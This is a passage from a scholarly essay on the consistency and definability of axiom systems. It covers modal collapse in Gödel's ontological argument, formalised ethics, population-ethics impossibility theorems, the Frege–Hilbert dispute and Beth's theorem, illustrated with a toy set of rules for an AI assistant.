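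*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) repeats the work in a second proof assistant. The port covers all thirty files of the 2025 study, and a comparison program found that the 548 pairs of statements matched. Lean confirmed that three versions of the 1970 axioms are inconsistent. The versions differ in whether words such as "everything" cover only the beings that exist at a world. The proof uses axioms 2, 4 and 5 and the assumption that there is at least one world, since the axioms would all be trivially true if there were none. Lean's core has no model finder, so the port records Nitpick's results without repeating them. This makes little difference for Scott's axioms, since one can check their one-being model by hand.

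### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. Many readers find this consequence unacceptable. Philosophers call it modal collapse, and Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out in 1987.

The derivation starts from two theorems of Scott's version. One is that there is necessarily a God-like being. The other is that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being, so it necessarily implies every property such a being has. Suppose it is raining. The God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining. Necessarily, anything God-like has that property, and there is necessarily something God-like. So it is necessarily raining. The same reasoning works for any other truth.

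A consistency check does not reveal this collapse. Nitpick's model has only one world, where whatever is true is trivially necessary, so nothing in it looks wrong. To detect the collapse, one has to try to prove it, or add the sentence "something is true but not necessarily true" and check again. Adding that sentence, which most people believe but nobody had written down as an axiom, makes the axioms inconsistent.

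Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether this counts against the argument. Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel welcomed the collapse, while others have changed the axioms to avoid it. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* traces it to axiom 3. Given some of the other conditions on "positive", the property of being such that it is raining is positive at exactly the worlds where it is raining. If positive properties are necessarily positive, rain is then necessary wherever it occurs. Benzmüller describes a model with two worlds and one being, where a property is positive at a world exactly when the being has it there. The being is God-like at both worlds, but axiom 3 fails and some truths are not necessary. Melvin Fitting avoided the collapse in another way, by applying "positive" to fixed sets of individuals instead of concepts that can pick out different individuals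 at different worlds, so the kind of thing "positive" applies to matters even when the word is undefined.

In 2013 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote that the critical discussion of the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility". For example, a prover can derive modal collapse but can't determine whether it is a reason to give up an axiom.

### Kantian and Gewirthian ethics

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) have applied the same tools to moral theories. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* proposes LogiKEy, a framework in which a designer writes an ethical theory in higher-order logic and experiments on it with provers and model finders. The researchers intend such theories to govern autonomous systems.

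Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, formalised Kant's Formula of Universal Law, under which we should act only on maxims that we could also will as universal laws. A maxim here consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. In one example, someone who is short of money falsely promises to pay back a loan in order to get quick cash. Singh's axiom prohibits a maxim if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. The false promise is prohibited because lenders would stop lending if everyone made false promises to get loans.

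Singh added this axiom to an existing logic of obligation and ran Nitpick twice. The first run produced a counterexample with one world and one person, which showed that the axiom did not already follow from the logic. The second produced a model with one world and two persons, which showed that the enlarged theory is consistent. Singh also found that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it covers badly formed maxims, whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh restricted the axiom to well-formed maxims and argued that the others can't guide action.

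As printed, however, the formula for "well-formed" is much stronger than this description. It requires both "if the circumstances hold, then the person performs the act" and "if the circumstances hold, then the goal holds" to be false at every world. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the axiom covers only maxims whose circumstances hold at every world, whose goal holds at none, and on which the person never acts. A consistency check cannot detect this kind of mismatch between a formula and its description.

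The logic's axioms restrict "obligatory" without defining it. To prove that lying is wrong, Singh also had to add assumptions about belief, in particular that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. The proof uses "believes" only through these assumptions.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from the idea of acting for a purpose. In his argument, an agent reasons: "I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me. I therefore have a right to them." Gewirth concluded that every agent who acts for purposes has this right, and called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) reconstructed the argument in Isabelle, using a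 logic that can handle the word "I". They found and fixed minor problems and confirmed that the repaired argument is valid. Using Nitpick, they also showed that their combined logic does not imply that whatever is the case is obligatory.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked whether Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency follows from its premises, not whether those premises are true. In their formalisation, the function that picks out the speaker is an uninterpreted constant, and "good" is introduced through premises about what agents value. András Kornai has proposed the principle as a way to make a future AI respect human rights. As Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain, his proposal assumes that the AI can recognise humans as agents who act on purposes of their own, and no derivation can ensure that.

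Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives contradictions a more central role. To test a maxim, Olson supposes that an agent wills it and wills that everyone act on it. The maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from this supposition and background facts about the world. Olson derives by hand that it is wrong to make a false promise for money, murder a rival for a job, or never help anyone. Olson leaves "does", "wills" and "causes" undefined, but gives a few rules of inference for willing and causing, such as that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Olson assumes that the background facts are consistent and leaves a theory of models for future work.

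That assumption is hard to satisfy. One of Olson's rules lets one infer "if an agent wills p, the agent wills q" from "if p then q", and the derivations apply it to ordinary background facts. Suppose Karli, the agent in the examples, has no travel money. Then "if Karli has travel money, Karli has no travel money" is true in standard logic, because its first part is false. By the rule, if Karli wills to have travel money, Karli also wills not to have it, which another rule forbids. The background facts are therefore inconsistent whenever someone wills something they lack, whatever "wills" means. An inconsistent background makes every maxim impermissible. One could restrict the rule to logical truths, but the three derivations would then need another justification for the steps that rely on background facts.

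Olson discusses a different limitation, concerning how people describe an act. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" may be a true description of a murder, and a maxim worded that way might pass the test.

### "Better than" as a primitive term

Contradictions among value judgements can be much simpler than Gödel's. *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), by the philosopher Michael Huemer, compares three possible populations. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes, and any life above zero is worth living.

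| World | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Four judgements about these worlds seem plausible:

1. It is an improvement to make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living. So A+ is better than A.
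2. If two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution, that one is better. So Z is better than A+.
3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. Z is not better than A, since everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in Z has a life barely worth living.

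The first three imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the fourth, whatever "better than" means.

Any three of the four judgements are consistent. A ranking by average welfare puts A first, Z second and A+ last, and violates only the first judgement. A ranking by the welfare of the best-off person puts A+ first and Z last, and violates only the second, though few people would defend that ranking. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, among others, have argued against the third. Huemer rejected the fourth and accepted that Z is better than A, which Derek Parfit had named the Repugnant Conclusion. A ranking by total welfare also puts Z above A.

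Gustaf Arrhenius proved more general results. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) shows that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three modest conditions has at least one of three unattractive consequences. The first is the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is that adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are. The third is that an unequal population can be better than an equally large one with perfect equality and higher average welfare. Some philosophers, like Huemer, replied that the Repugnant Conclusion is acceptable. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) then proved a theorem with a weaker condition in place of the ban on that conclusion, so accepting the conclusion is no longer enough to avoid the impossibility.

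Peter Eckersley applied these theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). An objective function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. The theorems imply that any such ranking of populations violates some strong moral intuition. Eckersley concluded that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in this strict sense, and proposed uncertain objectives instead.

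An uncertain objective might leave some outcomes unranked. If we weaken Huemer's first judgement to "A+ is not worse than A", we can make all four judgements true by ranking Z above A+ and leaving A unranked against both. An uncertain objective might instead spread probability over several complete rankings. Every complete ranking obeys the third judgement, so it must violate at least one of the other three. The probabilities of violating each of those three therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is violated with a probability of at least a third. Eckersley proved lower bounds of this general kind.

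The theorems do not show that a complete ranking is a mistake. Someone who finds Huemer's defence convincing can give a system a ranking by total welfare without contradicting themselves. Leaving A and Z unranked also has a drawback, because a system that has to choose between them gets no guidance from its objective. I think Eckersley's argument is strongest when the people a system affects disagree about which judgement to give up, since any complete ranking then gives up a judgement that some of them would keep.

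### Ways out of a contradiction

No interpretation makes inconsistent sentences all true, so nobody can rescue the 1970 axioms with a better account of "positive", or Huemer's four judgements with a better account of "better than". People can still change the sentences, and the proof of the contradiction narrows down which ones to consider. The proof for Gödel's axioms does not use axioms 1 and 3, so changing only those would not help. Logic alone does not determine which of the sentences it does use should change. One could keep Gödel's definition of essence and drop the axiom that necessary existence is positive. Scott's clause seems the better repair because it fits the usual idea of an essence and because Gödel had once included it.

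One can also object that the formulas misrepresent what people meant. An interpretation gives each symbol a single reading throughout, but people often use one word in two senses. Huemer's principles concern which world is better with respect to utility. Someone who denies that Z is better than A may mean better all things considered. With a separate symbol for each sense, the four judgements no longer contradict one another. But the objection succeeds only if there are two relations, which the critic would have to show.

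The same could happen with the assistant rules. They become inconsistent once the company adds that someone has requested a harmful act, and no definition of harm will change that. But suppose the company's lawyers wrote rule 1, using "allowed" to mean permitted by law, and its sales staff wrote rule 2, using it to mean permitted by the customer contract. If each meaning gets its own symbol in place of Allowed, all four sentences can be true together. The company would still have to decide what the assistant does when a customer requests something that the contract permits and the law forbids.

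## Frege's objection: consistent sentences with inconsistent meanings

Giving each sense of "allowed" its own symbol can remove a contradiction, but separate symbols can also hide a contradiction when the ideas they stand for are connected. A nightmare is a kind of dream, so "Jones had a nightmare" contradicts "Jones had no dream". But if an author writes the first sentence as Nj and the second as ¬Dj, with N and D as primitive terms, a program will report that the two formulas are consistent. Philosophers usually discuss this problem through a dispute between Frege and Hilbert that began in December 1899.

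### The letters and essays

Frege wrote to Hilbert on 27 December, a few months after Hilbert's book on geometry appeared. He complained that the book leaves it unclear what a point is. Readers first think of the points of Euclidean geometry, and later find Hilbert treating a pair of numbers as a point. Frege also saw no need to prove the axioms consistent, because he took axioms to be truths that we know without proof, in geometry through spatial intuition, and truths can't contradict one another. Hilbert replied two days later, as quoted by Dean, that he had always said "the exact reverse". He wrote that if arbitrarily chosen axioms do not contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist.

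Frege sent a long answer on 6 January 1900, and Hilbert replied with a postcard saying he was too busy to continue. The editor Friedrich Kambartel notes in the introduction to these letters in *Gottlob Freges Briefwechsel* (Frege, 1980) that Hilbert never took up Frege's arguments in detail. Hilbert also declined to have the letters published, so Frege restated his case in two essays of 1903, translated as *On the Foundations of Geometry* (Frege, 1960). Alwin Korselt defended Hilbert in print, and Frege answered him in a second series of essays in 1906.

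In his 1903 essays, Frege argues against checking axioms for consistency while their terms are undefined. If the axioms are meant to give "point" its sense, they have no sense themselves until the whole list is complete, and "it is pointless to inquire whether senseless propositions are contradictory". If the axioms do have a sense and are true, the inquiry is unnecessary. This argument assumes that only meaningful statements can contradict one another. Hilbert was asking whether anyone could derive both a sentence and its negation from the axioms, which depends on the form of the sentences and not on their sense.

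Relying on truth doesn't help someone writing a specification either, because they usually write the rules before knowing whether anything will satisfy them. Frege discussed such cases in the letter of 6 January, where he asked how one could show that several requirements do not conflict. He answered that the only way he knew was "to point to an object that has all those properties". This is close to exhibiting a model, except that Frege wanted the words to keep their meanings.

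### From a general case to a particular one

Frege's main objection concerns the step from Hilbert's pairs of numbers back to geometry. One can set it out as follows:

1. Consistency is a property of sets of thoughts. By a thought Frege meant what a sentence expresses, which French and German speakers can share, and not an event in someone's mind.
2. A thought has a fixed subject matter, so nobody can reinterpret it. If someone changes what "point" stands for, the sentence expresses a different thought.
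3. Hilbert's axioms therefore express one set of thoughts when "point" means a point, and another set when it means a pair of numbers.
4. Hilbert showed that the thoughts about numbers are true, given ordinary arithmetic, and so consistent. He also showed that the general pattern of the axioms is consistent, because the numbers fit it.
5. If a general pattern is consistent, it does not follow that every special case of it is.
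6. So Hilbert did not show that the thoughts about points and lines are consistent.

Frege explained the fifth step in a letter of 29 July 1900 to Heinrich Liebmann, a mathematician at Göttingen. Hilbert had widened the field so that Euclidean geometry became one case among many, and had found his examples in the wider field. But when one returns to the narrower field, Frege wrote, "contradictions might enter in just because of the restriction". For example, many four-sided figures have equal sides and no right angle, but no rectangle does, so these conditions become contradictory when the discussion is restricted to rectangles. Frege concluded in 1903 that there would be innumerable geometries, each with its own concept of a point, and that one would have to check each separately for consistency.

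Hilbert would not have recognised the step Frege was attacking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he saw only one question, whether the structure the axioms describe is consistent, and any interpretation that makes the axioms true shows that it is. He was right about that question, because a derivation stays the same however one reads the primitive terms. Frege's objection has force only if thoughts can conflict even when nobody can derive a contradiction from the sentences that express them.

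### Nightmares and points on a line

The nightmare example comes from the encyclopedia, not from Frege. To show that Nj and ¬Dj are consistent, let j be the number 7, let N be the set of prime numbers, and let D be the set of numbers greater than 12. Both formulas are then true, since 7 is prime and not greater than 12. But if we replace "nightmare" with "disturbing dream", the first sentence becomes "Jones had a disturbing dream", which implies that Jones had a dream. The contradiction is now visible in the form of the sentences. It was hidden before because the single symbol N stood for a complex idea.

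The encyclopedia's second example is closer to the original dispute:

- B is between A and C.
- B is not between C and A.

No contradiction follows from these two sentences alone. If the points are numbers and "B lies between A and C" means that A is less than B and B is less than C, both sentences are true when A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. With the ordinary meaning of "between", they can't both be true, because a point between A and C is also between C and A.

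The pair contradicts Hilbert's full list of axioms, because one of his axioms of order lets A and C change places. Geometers had studied these concepts for two thousand years, and Hilbert was trying to state every connection that their proofs required. The example would count against his method only if some connection were still missing. Frege mentioned in his first letter that he had tried to axiomatise geometry himself and thought he could manage with fewer primitive terms, so he may have been able to define some of Hilbert's terms using others. None of that work survives. Frege never showed a hidden contradiction in Hilbert's geometry, and there is no evidence that he believed there was one.

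### Consistency and existence

Frege also rejected Hilbert's claim that consistent axioms guarantee the existence of the things they define. In the letter of 6 January he considered the sentences "A is an intelligent being", "A is omnipresent" and "A is omnipotent". Even if these do not contradict one another, he argued, it does not follow that such a being exists. In 1903 he imagined an author who introduces "objects which we call gods" with two axioms, that every god is omnipotent and that there is at least one god. He remarked that if this were a legitimate way to establish existence, it would vindicate the ontological proof of God.

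The completeness theorem partly supports Hilbert, since any consistent set of first-order axioms has a model. But a model of Frege's three sentences need not contain anything divine, so finding one may teach us nothing about God. For example, the three sentences are true if A is the number 2 and "intelligent", "omnipresent" and "omnipotent" mean even, prime and less than ten.

Hilbert told Frege that the sentence "Every equation has a root" is true as soon as one can add it to the other axioms of arithmetic without risking a contradiction. Dean thinks Hilbert probably meant true in some structure, not true without qualification. The sentence is false in the real numbers, where x² + 1 = 0 has no root, but true in the complex numbers, where that equation has two. Adding such a sentence to the axioms is a reasonable way to introduce new kinds of number. Outside mathematics, according to the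 encyclopedia, presumably even Hilbert would have agreed that existence does not follow from consistency.

Hilbert's later writings fit this. In 1925 he wrote that Euclidean geometry is consistent, but that its consistency does not imply that it applies to reality, since physical space might be finite. Dean also quotes a note from about the same time in which Bernays says that existence no longer equals consistency in Hilbert's new theory of proofs. The new consistency proofs were meant to show that reasoning about an infinite system leads to no contradiction, and they did not need to exhibit the system. Similarly, a company can require, without contradiction, that an assistant recognise every harmful act in advance, but this does not show that anyone could build such an assistant.

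### Did Frege misunderstand Hilbert?

For a long time most mathematicians thought that Frege had misunderstood Hilbert. The logician Heinrich Scholz, whom Kambartel quotes, wrote that nobody now doubted that Frege had been unable to grasp how Hilbert had transformed the idea of a science. Kambartel, however, thought that Frege's logical objections were correct.

Michael Resnik, Gregory Currie and Michael Dummett have argued that Frege was mistaken about the consistency proofs because he failed to notice that Hilbert's result about sentences also applies to thoughts. If someone proved a contradiction from the thoughts about points and lines, they could write the proof out in sentences, and Hilbert's reinterpretation would turn it into a proof of a contradiction in arithmetic.

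This reply assumes that a proof never depends on what "point" and "line" mean. Patricia Blanchette, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article, denies that Frege accepted this. In *Reply to Cook, Rossberg and Wehmeier* (Blanchette, 2015), she argues that more follows from a thought, in his view, than one can formally derive from the sentence expressing it, because a simple word may express a complex idea. Her main evidence is Frege's work on arithmetic. He held, for instance, that two multiples of a number always add up to another multiple of it, and that this follows from two laws of addition:

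(m + n) + p = m + (n + p) and n = n + 0.

If "multiple" is a primitive term, it does not follow, because neither law mentions multiples. But suppose we analyse a multiple of 3 as a number that can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 3. Then 6 is 0 + 3 + 3 and 9 is 0 + 3 + 3 + 3, and we can use the two laws to rearrange their sum into 0 with 3 added five times. The same reasoning works for any multiples of 3. If analysing a word can reveal that one thought follows from others, it can also reveal that several thoughts conflict. A model in which the word is an arbitrary label can't rule out such a conflict. Blanchette concludes that Hilbert's proofs establish consistency in his sense but not in Frege's.

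Her reading has difficulties, as she acknowledges in her article. Frege does not explicitly mention the analysis of concepts when he criticises Hilbert's proofs. In 1906 he also sketched a method that looks much like Hilbert's. To show that a thought does not follow from some others, one replaces the non-logical words in all the sentences, always using the same new word for the same old one. If the premises become true sentences and the supposed conclusion becomes a false one, the original conclusion does not follow from the original premises. If Frege allowed any non-logical word to be replaced in this way, the meanings of those words made no difference to him after all.

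However, Frege never settled which words must stay fixed, or whether one must analyse the others before replacing them. Without this analysis, the pair about Jones passes the test, because one can replace "nightmare" with "prime" and "dream" with "greater than twelve". If "nightmare" must first be analysed as "disturbing dream", the word "dream" occurs in both sentences, and no replacement makes both true. So Frege's method is compatible with Blanchette's reading if he meant it for sentences whose words are already fully analysed.

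According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Wilfrid Hodges argued against Blanchette's interpretation in 2004. She defended it in 2007 in *Frege on Consistency and Conceptual Analysis*, where she discusses the example about multiples. That example dates from 1881, well before the dispute, so it is better evidence for her account of how Frege understood proof in general than for what he meant in his letters to Hilbert.

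Other scholars trace the objection to Frege's view of axioms. Antonelli and May (2000), in *Frege's New Science*, propose that he could not conceive of an axiom that was not true. Tappenden (2000), in *Frege on Axioms, Indirect Proof, and Independence Arguments in Geometry*, distinguishes two ways to ask whether the parallel axiom is independent. One is to suppose that it is false and see whether this contradicts the other axioms, and the second is to ask whether it can be inferred from them. Logicians now treat these as equivalent. Tappenden argues that Frege rejected only the first, because he held that we can draw inferences only from truths and that it makes no sense to suppose an axiom false. Few people now share that view, and anyone writing a specification would find it hard to adopt, since testing a set of rules involves supposing that some of them fail.

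Blanchette's reading best fits Frege's practice in arithmetic, though Frege's letters leave room for Tappenden's. Even if she is wrong about Frege, the content-sensitive notion of consistency she describes matters to anyone who wants to apply a specification. A company needs to know whether its rules conflict given what "harm" and "request" mean, and it can't find out by interpreting those words as relations among numbers.

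### Writing the meanings down

One can deal with the nightmare example by adding the missing connection as an axiom:

∀x(Nx → Dx): everyone who had a nightmare had a dream.

This axiom and Nj imply Dj, which contradicts ¬Dj. In 1952 Carnap proposed adding such axioms for other words and called them meaning postulates. One of his examples was that no bachelor is married. Hilbert's axiom that a point between A and C is also between C and A serves the same purpose.

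Meaning postulates turn much of what Frege wanted into an ordinary consistency problem. A model finder can search for an interpretation that makes the rules and the postulates true together, still without access to what the words mean. The postulates also make assumptions explicit, so two people who disagree about whether an insult is a harm can each add their own postulate and check whether the rules are consistent with it.

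The check covers only the connections somebody has written down. Even with the postulate about nightmares, "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones did not sleep" are consistent. To get a contradiction, one has to add that whoever dreams is asleep. That postulate introduces a new word, "asleep", which has its own connections, for example to "awake" and "unconscious". In a review of Blanchette's *Frege's Conception of Logic*, Øystein Linnebo attributes to Frege the view that there is no safe way to establish that one has reached the final analysis of a claim.

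An author can discover that a list of postulates is incomplete by finding something that obviously should follow from it but doesn't. No corresponding test shows that a list is complete, because one would have to compare the postulates with everything the words mean, and the formulas contain only what somebody has already put into them. Nor does a long search that finds no contradiction prove that there is none. In notes from 1914 that Tappenden quotes, Frege imagined denying the parallel axiom and drawing one inference after another without meeting a contradiction. He wrote that we would become more and more inclined to think the axiom unprovable, but we would not have proved that it is.

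Carnap answered that an author decides which postulates to adopt and does not have to discover them. If a programmer introduces the term "level-two request" and announces that it means nothing beyond the three postulates given for it, the list of postulates is complete because the programmer says so. This answer works well for invented terms but badly for "harm". A company could stipulate that only the injuries on its list are harms, but this will not reassure a customer who suffers a different injury.

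W. V. Quine doubted that there is a definite set of analytic truths to list. A sentence is analytic if it is true solely because of what its words mean. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that attempts to explain "analytic" rely on ideas such as sameness of meaning, which are just as unclear. He also objected that labelling certain sentences of a formal language analytic does not explain what the label means. He said he did not know whether "Everything green is extended" was analytic.

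Some cases seem easy to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an argument that appears to hold by analysis alone: Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin. The postulate about dreaming is harder. "Dream" may mean an experience during sleep, or people may have first picked out a familiar kind of experience and then learned that it happens only to sleepers. If no fact settles such cases, there may be no correct answer as to whether a list of meaning postulates is complete. Consistency in the sense that Blanchette ascribes to Frege would then be somewhat indefinite too.

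Quine's doubts are a much smaller problem for the practice of adding postulates. A solver treats "whoever dreams is asleep" the same way whether it is a definition or a discovery. Someone checking whether a specification fits the world only needs the added sentence to be true, so they have no reason to add only truths about meaning.

### A fact that breaks the assistant rules

The assistant rules are consistent, as the model with one person and one harmless act showed. Now add a fact about customers:

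∃a∃x∃y(Requests(x,a) ∧ Harms(a,y)): some person requests an act that harms someone.

As already described, rule 2 implies that the requested act is allowed, and rule 1 implies that it is not. The derivation of this contradiction does not use rule 3, which already follows from the added sentence.

Analyzing the words "harm" and "request" would not have revealed this conflict, because it depends on whether anyone has ever asked an assistant for help with a poisoning. Someone who understands both words perfectly would still have to read the messages or know something about people to find that out. So even a complete list of meaning postulates, if one existed, would leave the rules looking consistent.

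Often a conflict depends on both a claim about meaning and a fact. Suppose the company introduces a primitive term Deceives, and one of its lawyers proposes that deceiving a person always harms that person. The rules are consistent with this proposal, since there might be no deceptive requests. Now suppose a customer has asked for help to lure a friend to a surprise party with a false story. The rules are also consistent with this fact, as long as no sentence connects deceiving with harming. Together, the proposal and the fact imply that someone has requested a harmful act, and the contradiction returns. Many people would say that a surprise party harms nobody. If so, the lawyer's proposal is false and the company should reject it. A solver can show that the company has to choose, but it can't determine whether the lawyer is right.

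### Why only one of the verdicts is final

If the rules had been inconsistent to begin with, further information about customers could not have made them consistent. In standard logic, a derivation of a contradiction remains correct when someone adds more sentences, provided each term keeps a single meaning throughout. Some systems for reasoning with exceptions work differently and let new information cancel an earlier conclusion.

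Added sentences can overturn a finding of consistency, because they can rule out models but cannot create new ones. With two persons and one act, the three terms have 32 possible assignments. Three of them satisfy the assistant rules: the company allows the act, it harms nobody, and only the first person, only the second or both request it. If we add that both persons request the act, one model remains. If we add instead that someone requests a harmful act, none remain. No added sentence could make any of the other 29 assignments satisfy the rules. Linnebo describes the same asymmetry in Frege's dispute with Hilbert, where further analysis may overturn a finding of consistency but not one of inconsistency.

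If all the rules in a set are true under the intended interpretation, adding other truths about the same persons and acts cannot produce a contradiction, because no contradiction follows from truths. This is why Frege thought that genuine axioms need no consistency proof. But if even one rule is false under that interpretation, its negation is true, and adding that negation to the rules produces a contradiction.

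As long as no customer requests a harmful act, the company can make rules 1 and 2 true by allowing exactly the acts that customers request. But the rules also cover requests that nobody has made yet. A log of a million harmless requests does not show that the rules are true, because the next request could be for help with a poisoning, which would show that they are false.

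## Whether axioms can fix what their terms refer to

Axioms alone cannot narrow the interpretations of the primitive terms to the intended one. Adding true sentences about persons, requests and harms can only rule out models, and it does remove many unwanted interpretations. But others remain however many truths one adds, and logicians can describe many of them precisely.

### One structure, many systems of objects

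Axioms define a class of interpretations without identifying a particular one, and this is the defensible part of the old idea that axioms "implicitly define" their terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly defines the class of arrangements that lawyers call trusts, using a sentence like this: one person has transferred some property to a second, who holds it for the benefit of a third. A reader learns from the sentence what a trust is, but not who takes part in any particular one. The first person and the property might be Alfonso Arblaster and the derelict land behind his house, or an heiress and her yacht.

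Many of the interpretations in such a class are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. Two interpretations are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that each relation holds among objects of the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, quotes an example from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, in which each person in a group is represented by a dot, and two dots are joined by a line whenever the two people are acquainted. For example, if somebody in the group knows everybody else, some dot has a line to every other dot. Any sentence whose only non-logical term is "acquainted" is true of the people exactly when it is true of the drawing, with "acquainted" read as "joined by a line". No list of such sentences can therefore determine whether "acquainted" refers to the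 relation between the people or the relation between the dots.

### Padoa's method

Axioms can still fix one term relative to others. The Italian logician Alessandro Padoa stated a test for whether they do, which MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, quotes. A term is not definable from the others if some interpretation makes the axioms true and they remain true when only that term's meaning changes.

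The assistant rules do not define Allowed in terms of Harms and Requests. If they implied a definition of the form "an act is allowed if and only if …", with only Harms and Requests on the right-hand side, any two models with the same persons, acts, harms and requests would have the same allowed acts. But the rules leave open whether a harmless act that nobody requests is allowed. In a world with one person and two harmless acts, of which the person requests only the first, the company can allow either the first act alone or both. These choices give two models of the rules that differ only on Allowed.

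Small changes to this world show that the rules do not define Harms or Requests either. If nobody requests the second act and the company forbids it, the rules are true whether the act is harmful or harmless. If the second act is harmless and allowed, the rules are true whether or not the person requests it. To test Allowed with a model finder, the user writes the rules twice, once with Allowed and once with a new term, Permitted, keeps Harms and Requests the same in both copies, and asks for a model in which some act is allowed but not permitted.

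The company could define Allowed by adding a rule that every act that harms no person is allowed. Together with rule 1, this implies

∀a(Allowed(a) ↔ ¬∃x Harms(a,x)),

and no two models can then agree on Harms and differ on Allowed. But the definition is useful only to someone who already knows which acts are harmful.

*Definitions and Nondefinability in Geometry* (Smith 2008) describes a dispute in geometry that Padoa's method also settled. In 1904 Oswald Veblen published axioms for Euclidean geometry with "point" and "between" as the only primitive terms, and defined congruence using a further construction. Federigo Enriques objected in 1907 that the axioms did not determine this construction uniquely. Alfred Tarski showed in 1935 how to prove that betweenness cannot define congruence. If all horizontal distances in the plane are doubled, straight lines stay straight, and a point between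 two others stays between them. Suppose two segments are now called "congruent" if they would have the same length after the stretching. All the axioms are still true, since the stretched plane is also a Euclidean plane. But the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which used to be congruent, no longer are.

In 1908 Mario Pieri built Euclidean geometry on points and a single relation, that two points are equally far from a third. He used this relation to define a straight line, with P lying on the line through O and Q if the sphere around O through P meets the sphere around Q through P only at P. He could then define the rest of geometry, including "between". Nobody can use his definitions to find out what "equally far" refers to, because they all depend on it.

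### Beth's theorem

When Padoa's method finds two models that differ on a term, the axioms do not define that term. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth proved that for first-order theories the converse is also true. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states the theorem as the equivalence of two conditions on a theory T and one of its terms, P:

- **Implicit definability:** any two models of T with the same objects and the same readings of all the other terms also agree on P.
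- **Explicit definability:** there is a formula φ, containing none of the non-logical terms except the others, such that T implies ∀x(P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

If the axioms imply an explicit definition of P, then any two models that agree on the domain and all the other terms must also agree on P. Beth proved the converse, that if all such models agree on P, the axioms imply an explicit definition of it.

This limits what adding axioms can do. In first-order logic, even a rich theory can fix the meaning of a term such as "harm" relative to its other terms only if those terms can define it. A formula in the other terms can then replace "harm" throughout the theory. If no such formula exists, the meaning of "harm" stays open even after the other terms have their meanings.

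The theorem does not hold if one considers only finite models. Suppose people stand in a queue, the first is "odd", and exactly one of any two neighbours is odd. These conditions settle who is odd in every finite queue, but no first-order formula about the order of the queue alone can define "odd". So a user who runs Padoa's method on a model finder and finds no two finite models that differ only in the term being tested has not shown that a definition exists.

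Van Benthem connects the theorem with a popular idea in ethics, that moral facts supervene on other facts, meaning that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. This has the same form as implicit definability. It appeals to people who think that harm depends entirely on what happens to bodies and minds but doubt that anyone can define it in those terms. If the dependence holds across all models of some first-order theory, a definition of harm in those terms follows from that theory. A defender of supervenience can reply that it holds only across situations that are really possible, which may not include every model, or that no first-order theory describes those situations. Even if a definition exists, it might be far too long to use.

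### Axioms with only one structure

Axioms can determine the structure of their models without determining what their terms refer to. Suppose the company adds to the assistant rules a requirement that there be exactly one person and exactly one act. As the table of eight assignments showed, only one pattern then makes all the rules true. Any two models are therefore isomorphic, and logicians call such axioms categorical. But the "person" could still be anyone and the "act" could be any act. They could even be the numbers 7 and 12.

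The standard example is arithmetic. Under its second-order axioms, 0 is a number and not the successor of any number, every number has exactly one successor, different numbers have different successors, and a property belongs to every number if it belongs to 0 and to the successor of each number that has it. As *Peano's structuralism and the birth of formal languages* recounts, Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two systems that satisfy these axioms are isomorphic. The proof pairs the zero of the first system with the zero of the second, then pairs the successors of paired numbers with each other. By the last axiom, this pairing covers every number in both systems.

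The even numbers form a model of the Peano axioms if "successor" means "the number two greater". So do the days from today onwards, if time never ends, with "0" referring to today and "successor" meaning "the next day". A mathematician may not care which model is meant, since every arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in all of them. Someone who wants "0" to refer to a particular object needs something besides the axioms.

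First-order axioms can't describe an infinite system even up to isomorphism. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a first-order theory with an infinite model and a countable vocabulary has models of every infinite size, and models of different sizes can't be isomorphic. For example, the three axioms for Worse are true of both the natural numbers and the real numbers, and there are more real numbers than natural numbers.

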